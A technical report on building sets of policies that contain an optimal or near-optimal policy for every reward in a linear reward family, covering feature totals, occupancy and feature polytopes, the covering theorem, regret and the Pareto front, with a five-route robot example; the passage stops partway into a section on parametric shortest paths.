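# Constructing policy sets that cover every reward in a linear reward family

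## What does it mean for a set of policies to cover a family of rewards?

In planning and reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a reward function gives a numerical score to what happens as a result. Standard methods look for the policy that scores best under a single given reward function. Sometimes, however, a planner has to work before the reward is settled, knowing how the environment behaves and which quantities will matter, but not how much each will count. One response is to prepare several policies so that, whatever the final reward is, at least one of them is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Such a set covers the family of possible rewards.

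*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a public transport system that aims to reduce both travel times and pollution. Both have a price in money, but pollution credits trade on an open market, so their price keeps changing, and computing a new plan for a complex network every day may be infeasible. The operator can instead compute a set of plans once, with an optimal plan for every possible price, and look up the right one when the price is known. Another reason to prepare plans in advance is that people need time to get ready to use them. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a rescue team that plans for several possible layouts of a disaster area. Someone has to communicate each plan, train responders in it and approve it, so the number of plans matters even if a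 computer can produce them quickly.

### A policy's value as a dot product

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on s and a. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward received t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps after the start adds 8.1 to the sum.

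A linear reward family replaces the single reward function with a list of d features, φ(s, a, s′), which are numbers that describe a step: items collected, fuel burnt, minutes lost. A weight vector w holds one weight per feature and picks out one reward,

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

The weight set W contains the weight vectors that count as possible. Writing φₜ for the features of the step taken at time t, the value of a policy π under w is

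v(π, w) = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ(π) · w.

The middle step moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every step and expectation is linear. The remaining expectation, ψ(π), is the vector of feature totals, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature when the agent follows π from the start distribution. It does not depend on w. After computing or measuring the d totals for a policy, we can find its value under any reward in the family with d multiplications and some additions.

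The main assumption behind a linear reward family is that a reasonably short list of features, fixed before the reward is known, will be enough to express it. Linearity alone is a weak restriction. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can make the reward itself one of the features, though this requires knowing the reward. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, note that with one indicator feature per state (1 when the agent is there, 0 otherwise) the family contains every reward that depends on the state, but this requires as many weights as there are states.

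### Occupancy measures and successor features

Feature totals compress a fuller description of behaviour, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and action. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard discounted definition,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. If the run stopped at each step with probability 1 − γ, μ(s, a) would be the chance that it stopped just as the agent took action a in state s. For any reward, value is linear in the occupancy measure: (1 − γ) times the value equals the sum of μ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. Replacing the reward with a feature gives the corresponding feature total. Two policies may visit different states and still have equal feature totals, which makes them interchangeable for every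 reward in the family. With one indicator feature per state, the totals are the discounted visits to each state, so no information about state visits is lost. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws policies as points in this way.

Papers differ on where they include the factor 1 − γ, which affects comparisons of their numbers. This report includes it in the occupancy measure but not in the feature totals. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) includes it in the totals as well, so with γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 in that paper is a loss of 10 here.

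The successor features ψ(s, a; π) are the same expected discounted sums, but counted from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, instead of from the start distribution. Barreto and colleagues introduced the term for a generalisation of Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which counts future visits to states. Successor features equal the expected features of the present step plus γ times the expected successor features at the next state, under the action that π takes there. This is the usual recursion for values, with features in place of rewards, so in principle any method that learns values can learn successor features. Averaging ψ over the start distribution and π's first action gives the feature totals. The dot product of ψ(s, a; π) with w is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π, under the reward with weights w. The feature totals alone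 are not enough to calculate this value.

### What the agent knows, and when

Zahavy and colleagues explicitly assume that the tasks differ only in their rewards and that every reward is a linear combination of known features. In their set-up, the agent also sees the reward before it acts.

If the dynamics varied as well, a policy would have different feature totals in different versions of the environment, and one vector would no longer describe it. Lutz and colleagues allow for uncertainty over a finite list of decision processes that may differ in transitions as well as rewards, so they have to evaluate every policy in each process separately. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, require only that the agent can observe the features at each step, so "known features" need not mean that it has a formula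 for them in advance.

This problem differs from ordinary robust planning, in which the uncertainty never resolves and one policy must handle every possibility, because here the weights are revealed before a policy is chosen. The 2014 survey divides the process into a planning phase without the weights, a selection phase in which they are known, and an execution phase. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) studies a looser commitment, in which the agent reserves only a menu of first actions and plans everything after them once the weights are known. With a policy set, the agent only has to choose a policy at that point.

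The simplest way to make that choice is the set-max policy. Given a set Π of n policies and the revealed weights, it computes the n dot products ψ(π) · w, picks the policy with the largest, and follows that policy throughout. Its value is

V_Π(w) = the maximum of ψ(π) · w over the policies π in Π.

Zahavy and colleagues call this the most conservative sensible way of using a set, since it does exactly as well as the best member. Generalised policy improvement, which chooses afresh in every state, never does worse. Drawing a policy from the set at random does not meet this standard, because mixing the best member with a weaker one lowers the expected value. The choice also depends on the start distribution, because the totals do, so a set that covers every reward from one starting point may not do so from another.

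### An example with five routes

A robot must take one of five routes through a building, and on each it collects a fixed number of red and blue items. The (red, blue) feature totals, after any discounting, are A = (8, 0), B = (6, 5), C = (0, 8), D = (2, 2) and E = (3, 6). Items may be harmful, in which case their weight is negative. The table gives the value of each route under four weight vectors.

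| Weights (red, blue) | A | B | C | D | E | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 | C |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | B |
| (−1, −1) | −8 | −11 | −8 | −4 | −9 | D |

Route B is best for the even split, although it doesn't collect the most of either colour. Route D collects little of either colour, which helps only when both are harmful. Route E comes second in two rows and first in none, but we can't tell from four rows whether another weight vector would make it best.

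The last row matters only if the weight set allows negative weights, and papers differ on whether it does. Many, including the 2014 survey and Alegre and colleagues, use the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. Yang lets each weight range from −1 to 1. Zahavy and colleagues focus on the unit ball, the set of all vectors of length at most one, which includes vectors in every direction.

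Restricting weights to the simplex loses generality unless the features have the right structure. Alegre and colleagues say it loses none, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but rescaling cannot turn a negative weight into a positive one. A designer can fix this by listing every feature a second time with its sign reversed, so that a negative weight on the original becomes a positive weight on the copy. The simplex is also fully general if the features add up to the same constant at every step, as in a grid world that Zahavy and colleagues use, where each cell holds one kind of item or counts as "no item". Adding the same amount to all the weights then raises every policy's value equally, so any signed weight vector has a non-negative equivalent. The robot's red and blue counts have neither property, so the choice of weight set matters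 in that example.

### Exact coverage, epsilon-coverage and worst-case value

Let V(w) be the highest value that any policy at all can reach under w. The strictest standard for a set Π is exact coverage:

V_Π(w) = V(w) for every w in W.

A set that meets this condition is a convex coverage set. Many authors also require each member to be optimal for some weights. Even then the set may not be unique, because tied policies can replace one another. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "convex coverage set" for the smallest such set. A finite convex coverage set always exists when states and actions are finite. As the 2014 survey argues, fixing w gives an ordinary problem with a single reward, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. There are finitely many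 such policies, so together they cover every w, though with more policies than necessary.

If red items in the example have weight p and blue items have weight 1 − p, the five routes are worth 8p, 5 + p, 8 − 8p, 2 and 6 − 3p. Route C is best for p up to 1/3, B from 1/3 to 5/7, and A above 5/7, so {A, B, C} covers the simplex exactly. The set does not cover the signed weights, because at (−1, −1) its best routes are worth −8, while D is worth −4.

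The shortfall of 4 is the regret of the set at those weights, V(w) − V_Π(w). Epsilon-coverage puts a ceiling on it:

V(w) − V_Π(w) ≤ ε for every w in W.

Exact coverage is the case ε = 0. For any positive ε, the scale of the weights matters because doubling all the weights doubles the regret. A claim that a set is within 0.5 of optimal is therefore interpretable only if we know how large the weights can be. Alegre and colleagues define an approximate convex coverage set by this inequality, and Yang applies the same measure of loss to menus of first actions. Lutz and colleagues instead fix the number of policies and look for the set with the smallest maximum regret.

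The remaining standard measures only the value the agent obtains, without comparing it to the optimum. The worst-case value of a set is the minimum of V_Π(w) over W, and Zahavy and colleagues look for the set of n policies that maximizes it. The designer first fixes the set, an adversary then picks the weights, and the agent picks its best policy from the set after seeing them.

A small worst-case regret is not the same as a high worst-case value, and the five routes show how much the two can differ. The next table gives measurements for four sets over the simplex.

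| Policy set | Largest regret | Weights where it occurs | Lowest value | Weights where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | 3 | (0, 1) | 5 | (0, 1) |
| {A, C} | 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| {B, C} | 2 | (1, 0) | 5.33 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | none | 5.33 | (1/3, 2/3) |

{A, C} is the better pair by regret, but {B, C} is better by worst-case value. The worst-case value of {B, C} is 5.33, which is the highest possible because no route earns more than that at weights (1/3, 2/3). Adding A to {B, C} therefore doesn't raise the worst-case value, but it lets the robot collect 8 instead of 6 when only red items count.

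The gap grows when weights can be negative. Suppose each weight ranges from −1 to 1. At weights (−1, −1), every route has a value of −4 or less, so no set has a worst-case value above −4. Route D alone achieves this, because its value never falls below −4 in this range. A designer who cared only about the worst case could therefore choose just route D, even though it earns 0 at weights (1, −1), where route A earns 8.

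Exact coverage guarantees the best possible worst-case value, because V_Π then equals V everywhere, and ε-coverage guarantees a worst-case value within ε of the best possible. However, a high worst-case value does not guarantee either kind of coverage.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for regret in a related problem, where a user can state rewards only imprecisely and the planner must choose one policy. They observe that maximising worst-case value leads to conservative policies, because it optimises against the worst reward even if little can be gained under that reward. A policy has regret only where another policy would have done better. The same argument applies to sets of policies, as the example of route D shows. Worst-case value is still the natural measure when an absolute level matters, for instance if the robot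 has to earn its running costs on every trip. Someone who needs a value of at least 5 under every reward should choose {B, C} over {A, C}, whatever the regrets.

Coverage can also be measured by average regret. Alegre and colleagues state that they aim to minimise the expected regret over weights drawn uniformly at random. If this average is zero, coverage is exact, because regret is never negative and changes continuously with the weights. A small positive average is a weaker guarantee than a small ε, because regret can still be large on a few rewards.

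### One problem in two literatures

Two fields study this problem under different names. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, objectives such as speed and safety conflict, and the goal is to find a set of policies from which a user can choose. In research on successor features, the goal is transfer, meaning that an agent that has practised some tasks should do well on new ones in the same environment. Alegre and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two problems are the same when rewards are linear.

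The proof treats each of the d features of a transfer problem as an objective in a multi-objective decision process, which has a vector of rewards at each step, one per objective. The multi-objective value of an action is the expected discounted sum of these reward vectors, which is also the definition of successor features. A policy's value vector becomes its vector of feature totals, and a user's preferences over objectives become the weights of a task. A convex coverage set for the objectives is therefore a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every linear task. This equivalence lets methods developed for one problem be used on the other. For example, Alegre and colleagues used optimistic linear support, a multi-objective algorithm, to decide which tasks a successor-feature agent should practise.

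The equivalence fails outside the linear case. Suppose the robot's owner needs red and blue items in pairs, so that a trip is worth the smaller of the two counts. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between routes A and C, it collects four of each colour on average, and a trip with those counts would be worth 4. But each actual trip brings back only one colour and is worth nothing. With linear weights this ambiguity cannot arise, because the value of the average equals the average of the values. Mertens and colleagues, who examine such cases in detail, observe that multi-objective work has tended to keep a short list of objectives and allow non-linear preferences over them, while successor-feature work has tended to keep the weights linear and look for richer features. If a non-linear effect occurs within a single step, such as the injury from one hard collision, the designer can add it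 as another feature. This is harder when the effect depends on an accumulated total, such as a worker's exposure to a toxic substance over a month.

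## Which policies must the set contain?

When rewards are linear, the policies a covering set needs depend on the shapes of two polytopes. A polytope is a bounded shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, or vertices, and it generalizes the polygon to any number of dimensions. The occupancy polytope is the set of all achievable occupancy measures, and the feature polytope is the set of all achievable feature totals. A covering set needs one policy for each vertex of the feature polytope if the weights can point in any direction, but may need fewer if the weight set is smaller.

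### The occupancy polytope

The discounted visits to a state have to balance. An agent is in state s′ either because it started there or because its previous step led there, so every occupancy measure μ satisfies

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a) for every state s′,

where p₀ is the starting distribution and no entry of μ is negative. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* lists these conditions, the flow equations, and notes that they already make the entries of μ add up to one. (Summing over all states gives T = (1 − γ) + γT for the total T, so T = 1.)

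Every non-negative solution μ of the flow equations is also the occupancy measure of some policy. In state s, this policy takes action a with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, b) over all actions b, and it acts arbitrarily in states where that sum is zero. With these action probabilities fixed, the equations have only one solution because γ is less than 1, so μ must be this policy's occupancy measure. The achievable occupancy measures are therefore exactly the points that satisfy a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. This set is bounded, so it is a polytope.

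A small example comes from a larger environment in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The agent starts in state 1, and in each of two states it can stay or switch to the other. With γ = 0.5, the deterministic policies give these results:

| Policy | μ(1, stay) | μ(1, switch) | μ(2, stay) | μ(2, switch) | Discounted visits to states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
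| Stay in 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Move to 2 and stay there | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Alternate | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | (4/3, 2/3) |

Any weighted average of achievable occupancy measures is achievable too. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the first two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of the first two rows, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). An agent that cannot remember the toss can achieve the same occupancy measure by staying in state 1 with probability 2/3 at each step and always staying in state 2.

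The occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a vertex of the polytope, meaning a point that does not lie between two other points of the polytope. Suppose that the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy π were an average of two others, μ₁ and μ₂. It is zero for every action that π doesn't take, and two non-negative numbers can average to zero only if both are zero. So μ₁ and μ₂ are also zero for those actions, which means that both result from following π. But π has only one occupancy measure, so μ₁ and μ₂ must both equal it.

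Conversely, every vertex is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. If a policy visits k states and takes more than one action in some of them, its occupancy measure has more than k positive entries. Only the k flow equations for the visited states constrain those entries, so we can shift them both forwards and backwards along some direction without violating any equation. A small enough shift keeps them positive, so the original measure lies between two others and is not a vertex. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the same correspondence for long-run average costs. The proof assumes that, under every policy with fixed action probabilities, the process has a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Discounting makes this assumption unnecessary.

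Several policies can share a vertex. The two-state example has a fourth deterministic policy, which stays in state 1 but would switch back from state 2. It never reaches state 2, so it has the same occupancy measure as the first policy. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) describes the same duplication in problems with a fixed number of steps. A covering set never needs more than one of the policies that share a vertex.

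### From occupancy measures to feature totals

If φ̄(s, a) is the expected feature vector of a step in which the agent takes action a in state s, then

ψ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) · φ̄(s, a).

The map from occupancy measures to feature totals is linear, so it preserves weighted averages. Every occupancy measure is a weighted average of vertices, so every achievable vector of feature totals is a weighted average of the totals of deterministic policies. The achievable vectors therefore also form a polytope, the feature polytope. Each of its vertices must come from a vertex of the occupancy polytope, since a vertex cannot be an average of other points. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) state this result in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* for discounted problems in which every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, although the argument above doesn't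 need that condition.

Luo and Pappas point out that the converse can fail, since a vertex of the occupancy polytope may not map to a vertex of the feature polytope. Similarly, a cube can cast a hexagonal shadow, with two of the cube's eight corners falling inside the outline.

In the two-state example, the occupancy polytope is a triangle whose vertices are the three rows of the table. If the features are visits to each state, the feature polytope is only the line segment from (2, 0) to (1, 1). Alternating gives (4/3, 2/3), two thirds of the way along it. For any weights, the value of alternating is therefore one third of the value of staying in state 1 plus two thirds of the value of moving to state 2, so it can never be better than both. That changes if we add a third feature that counts switches. The totals become (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (4/3, 2/3, 2), which form a triangle again, and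 alternating is the best policy when switches earn a reward.

Random transitions can have the same effect. In a grid world from *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a designer chooses two bonuses, x₁ and x₂, that influence which path an agent takes. One deterministic policy makes a move that leads to either of two paths with equal probability. It is optimal only if both paths have equal value, which happens when x₁ = x₂ + 1. Under those bonuses, a policy that goes directly to one of the paths does equally well, so a covering set can leave out the first policy.

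For the robot with five routes, the feature polytope is the quadrilateral with vertices A = (8, 0), B = (6, 5), C = (0, 8) and D = (2, 2). Route E = (3, 6) is inside the quadrilateral because it lies just below (3, 6.5), the midpoint of B and C.

### The covering theorem

By the covering theorem, a finite set of policies contains an optimal policy for every weight vector if and only if, for each vertex of the feature polytope, it contains a policy whose feature totals equal that vertex. The proof uses two facts. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* contains versions of both for rewards that depend on the state.

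Every linear reward reaches its maximum at some vertex. Any achievable point x is a weighted average λ₁u₁ + … + λₘuₘ of the vertices. Its value under w is λ₁(w·u₁) + … + λₘ(w·uₘ), the same weighted average of the vertices' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

Second, every vertex is the unique best point for some weights. Take a vertex u, and let q be the nearest point to u among all weighted averages of the other vertices. Since u is not such an average, w = u − q is not zero, and under w the value of u exceeds that of q by the squared length of w. No weighted average z of the other vertices has a higher value than q under w, because otherwise a small step from q towards z would give an average closer to u than q is. So u has a higher value than every other vertex, and therefore than every other achievable point.

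For route B, the nearest point is q = (4.5, 3.5), slightly to A's side of the midpoint between A and C, and the weights are w = (1.5, 1.5). Under these weights, B is worth 16.5, E 13.5, A and C 12 each, and D 6.

The theorem follows from these two facts. A set that attains every vertex contains an optimal policy for any weights, by the first fact. If a set misses a vertex, then by the second fact there are weights under which every policy in the set is worse than the missing one. Yang notes that randomised policies don't make the set smaller, because each policy still has only one vector of feature totals and so cannot attain two vertices. For an agent that runs one policy throughout, the smallest covering set therefore has exactly as many policies as the feature polytope has vertices.

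This argument requires each vertex to be the unique optimum for some reward. The second fact in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* is only that each vertex is optimal for some reward. Every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so this weaker fact cannot show that a policy is necessary. Yang proves the stronger version as part of a theorem that a menu of first actions loses nothing exactly when the plans that begin with its actions reach every vertex.

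One of Yang's examples shows that an outcome can be optimal for some weights without being necessary. The possible outcomes include the four corners of a square, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the point (1, 2), halfway along the top edge. If only the second feature has value, (1, 2) ties for best with both top corners, but it is never the only best outcome for any weights. Alegre and colleagues' definition of a convex coverage set admits every feature vector that is optimal for at least one weight vector, so the set can include unnecessary points like (1, 2).

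The theorem also implies that we can check a set by testing one weight vector per vertex, provided that the vertex is the unique best point under those weights. Testing only the corners of the weight range can miss an outcome the set needs. In another of Yang's examples, the outcomes are (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), each weight ranges from −1 to 1, and the agent keeps only the first two outcomes. One of these two is optimal at all four corners, but at weights (1, 0) both are worth 0, while the missing outcome is worth 1.

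Preparing one policy for each feature is not enough either. In the robot example, that set would contain A for red items and C for blue items, but not B. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample with three states and two actions. The agent trains one policy for each reward that is positive for only a single state-action pair, and none of these policies is optimal for a reward that is positive in two states.

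### Which weights each vertex serves

Each vertex is the best point for a range of weight vectors. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* defines the reward region of an occupancy measure as the set of all reward functions for which it is optimal, and proves that no other occupancy measure is optimal in the interior of that region, so ties occur only on the boundaries. The same holds when feature totals replace occupancy measures and weights replace reward functions. The next table lists the regions for the robot, going anticlockwise through all directions of the (red, blue) weight vector.

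| Route | Best for weights in directions from | to | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −3) | (5, 2) | 130° |
| B | (5, 2) | (1, 2) | 42° |
| C | (1, 2) | (−3, −1) | 135° |
| D | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | 53° |

A region can cover a wide range of practical preferences. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that decides when to transmit over an unreliable link, where fewer transmissions mean larger estimation errors. When 30% of transmissions get through, a single deterministic policy is optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1. Solving the problem again with other penalties in that range would only find the same policy.

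Turner and colleagues define the same kind of set but use it to work out what behaviour is optimal under most reward functions. Their visit distributions are the discounted visits to each state under a deterministic policy, which are the feature totals when each state has its own indicator feature. A visit distribution is "non-dominated" if it is strictly better than all others for some reward function and some discount factor. This is the condition for being a vertex, except that the discount factor can vary. They use it to rule out behaviours such as alternating between two states, as in the earlier example.

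Turner and colleagues use the set to simplify calculating the average optimal value over many rewards. Each reward's optimal value is a maximum over visit distributions, and leaving out the dominated ones does not change that maximum. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this result as a corollary of a lemma corresponding to the first fact above.

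### Signed weights and the simplex

By the covering theorem, the policy set must contain the same policies for the unit ball, Yang's range of −1 to 1, and any other weight set that includes every direction. The simplex leaves out negative weights, so a policy set for it doesn't need route D, which is best only when both weights are negative.

In general, a set covers the simplex if and only if it attains every vertex that is the unique best point for some simplex weights. These vertices are necessary for the same reason as before. They are also sufficient, because weights at which different vertices tie form only thin slices of the simplex, so there are always weights nearby with a single best vertex. The set has no regret at those nearby weights, and regret changes continuously with the weights, so it has no regret at the ties either. The rule can fail for a thinner weight set. If the only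 possible weights are (1/3, 2/3), routes B and C tie for best, so the rule requires neither, but the agent still needs either B or C.

Restricting weights to the simplex loses generality when weights can be negative, contrary to the claim by Alegre and colleagues, because rescaling cannot make negative weights positive without changing preferences. For example, the components of (−1, −1) sum to −2, and dividing by −2 gives (0.5, 0.5). This reverses every preference, so Route B goes from the worst of the five to the best. The components of (1, −1) sum to zero, so we cannot divide by their sum.

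The paper's optimality theorem is correct for weights in the simplex, but its description of the result as covering any linearly expressible task is too broad. How much this matters depends on the features. In one test environment, a submarine collects treasure and the second feature is −1 at every step. Because this feature is already negative, the simplex leaves out only tasks that reward delay or penalise treasure. In another environment, the agent can pick up three types of object, and the features are zero in empty cells. The simplex then leaves out every task in which the agent should avoid one type of object, which is a more serious omission.

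Restricting the weights to the simplex is harmless when the agent has one indicator feature per state, because the features then add up to one at every step. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* describes the "vertex discovery problem" of finding the smallest set of policies that attains every vertex of the polytope of state visits. Alegre and colleagues argue that this is the same as finding a convex coverage set, which is true for these features even with simplex weights.

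For other features, the mirrored copies mentioned earlier restore the signed case. If the features are φ and −φ, with non-negative weights α and β that together add up to one, the value of a policy is

α · ψ(π) + β · (−ψ(π)) = (α − β) · ψ(π).

Any non-zero signed vector w can be represented by putting its positive components in α and the sizes of its negative components in β, then dividing everything by the sum of the absolute values of w's components. Dividing by a positive number preserves the optimal policies. For example, the weights (−1, −1) become (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Under these weights, route D, with totals (2, 2, −2, −2), is worth −2, while A and C are worth −4, E −4.5 and B −5.5. A set that covers the simplex for the four features must therefore contain D.

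Yang uses 1 − φ instead of −φ as the copy of a feature, so that if the feature is always 0 or 1, its copy is too. This works because all of Yang's paths have the same length, so the added 1s contribute the same amount to every plan's value. If some plans took longer than others, this amount would differ between them and could change which plan was best. The copy −φ does not have this problem.

When all plans have the same length, or run forever, one extra feature is enough. It can be a constant minus the sum of the original features, so that all the features add up to that constant at every step. Suppose the constant adds up to 11 over each of the robot's routes. The new feature then totals 3 for A, 0 for B, 3 for C, 7 for D and 2 for E, so route D is best when only the new feature has weight.

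### The Pareto front and the convex coverage set

Much of the multi-objective literature looks for the Pareto front instead. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its total is at least as high for every feature and higher for at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. This definition assumes that more of each feature is better, so it suits non-negative weights. Turner and colleagues define domination differently, taking every possible reward into account.

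None of the five single routes dominates E, because route B collects fewer blue items, and A and C each collect fewer of one colour. But E is never the best route for any linear weights. It comes closest to being the best at (1/3, 2/3), where it is worth 5 and routes B and C are each worth 5.33. If the robot can choose its route at random, tossing a coin between B and C gives average totals of (3, 6.5), which dominate E.

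| Route | Undominated among single routes | Undominated if random choices count | Necessary for the simplex | Necessary for all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D | no | no | no | yes |
| E | yes | no | no | no |

Routes D and E show that the set of undominated routes and the set of essential routes need not contain each other. A designer who keeps exactly the undominated single routes discards D, which is essential if items may be harmful, and keeps E, which no linear reward requires.

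Li and colleagues, and Luo and Pappas, show that when randomised policies are counted, the Pareto front lies on the boundary of the polytope and consists of flat pieces. For the robot, the front runs in straight lines from C to B to A. A convex coverage set for the simplex needs only these three corners, because any point between two corners has a value between theirs. Luo and Pappas also prove that every vertex on the front is optimal for some weights that are all strictly positive. When a weight is zero, a dominated policy can also be optimal. If a sixth route collected (8, 1), it would dominate A, but A would still tie for best at weights (1, 0). A covering set for the simplex could replace A with the new route.

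With two features, we can get the whole front from its vertices by joining neighbouring ones with straight lines, but Li and colleagues point out that with three or more, we must also work out which vertices share a face. This step is unnecessary for linear rewards but can matter for others. Luo and Pappas show that if total cost is any strictly increasing function of K separate costs, an optimal policy lies on the front and is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies. When they gave their sensor an S-shaped penalty for frequent transmission, the best policy was on an edge of the front, between two vertices.

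A policy off this front can still be the right choice when something other than the average matters. Someone who needs at least three red and six blue items on every trip has to choose route E, because no other single route brings back enough of both.

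## How many policies does exact coverage need?

The smallest set that covers every direction of the weights has one policy per vertex of the feature polytope. The robot with five routes needs four policies, or three if the weights lie in the simplex. In larger environments, the number depends on the number of features, how finely their totals can vary, and how much early choices restrict later ones. One or two policies are sometimes enough, but even with two features, the number needed can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

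### Why randomised policies do not reduce the number

Yang notes that a randomised policy cannot replace two vertices, because it still has only one vector of feature totals. If the robot tosses a coin between routes A and B, its average totals are (7, 2.5). At weights (5, 2), A, B and the mixture are all worth 40, but at weights (1, 0), the mixture is worth 7 and A is worth 8.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that infinitely many stochastic policies may be optimal for some weights, while a convex coverage set can be much smaller. Even without randomisation, the Pareto front can be far larger than necessary. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) constructs two-objective problems of depth d with 2ᵈ policies, all with different values and none dominated. For d = 3, two of the values are (0.101, 0.010) and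 (0.110, 0.001). The two numbers in each value have complementary digits, so they add up to 0.111 and all the values lie on one line. A planner that keeps every undominated policy stores 2ᵈ policies, but for linear rewards the two at the ends of the line are enough.

### An upper bound from counting policies

With |A| actions in each of |S| states, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies. Every vertex belongs to at least one of them, so a covering set never needs more. It needs exactly this many if each state-action pair has its own feature and the agent can start in any state. Every deterministic policy then has a different occupancy measure, and each of these measures is a vertex. With 20 states and four actions, that is about 1.1 trillion policies.

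The bound is usually far too high. Suppose a robot passes through ten stages, entering either a left or a right room at each, and can reach both rooms of the next stage from either room. Including a starting state and a final state, there are 22 states. The robot has a choice in 19 of them, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 deterministic policies. But these policies follow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different routes, because a policy's choice in a room it never enters doesn't affect its route. The features determine how many of these routes a covering set needs.

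### From one feature to many

With a single feature, the feature polytope is a segment or a single point, so two policies are enough, one that maximizes the feature's expected total and one that minimizes it. If the weight cannot be negative, the maximizing policy is enough. This holds however many different totals the policies can produce. In an example from Yang, the agent first moves at random to one of m states, the i-th with probability 2^(i−1)/(2ᵐ − 1), and there chooses a feature of 0 or 1. Each of the 2ᵐ deterministic policies has a different expected total. For m = 20 there are more than a million totals, but "always choose 0" and "always choose 1" form a covering set.

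At the other extreme, suppose the robot with ten stages has ten features, each recording whether it enters the right room at one stage. The routes are then the corners of a ten-dimensional box. All 1,024 are necessary, because any route is the only best one when we give weight 1 to the right rooms it enters and −1 to the others. Yang uses the same construction to show that d features can require 2ᵈ policies.

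This example depends on negative weights. If the weights lie in the simplex, entering every right room is always optimal, so one policy covers every reward. Adding ten more features for the left rooms brings the number of policies needed back to 1,024, because the weights can then reward any combination of left and right rooms.

Between these extremes, suppose a policy consists of m independent yes-or-no choices, each of which adds a fixed vector to the feature totals if the answer is yes. For given weights, the best answer is yes wherever the vector has a positive value. With two features, the weights at which one answer changes form a line through the origin, and m such lines divide the plane into at most 2m sectors. The best combination stays the same throughout a sector, so the covering set needs at most 2m policies. For d features, the standard formula for dividing a space by planes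 through the origin gives a maximum of

2 · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)],

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m − 1. For 20 choices, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, the results are:

| Features | Largest number of policies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 382 |
| 5 | 10,072 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

Having few features therefore keeps the policy set small when the agent's choices are independent. In most environments the choices are not independent, because an early choice determines which ones the agent faces later.

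### Two features can require a superpolynomial number

The main evidence comes from the parametric shortest path problem. In a directed graph without cycles, each edge e has a cost b_e + λa_e, such as its travel time plus a toll at price λ. The lowest-cost path from a start s to a target t changes with λ. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2018) studies the smallest set of paths that contains a lowest-cost path for every λ.

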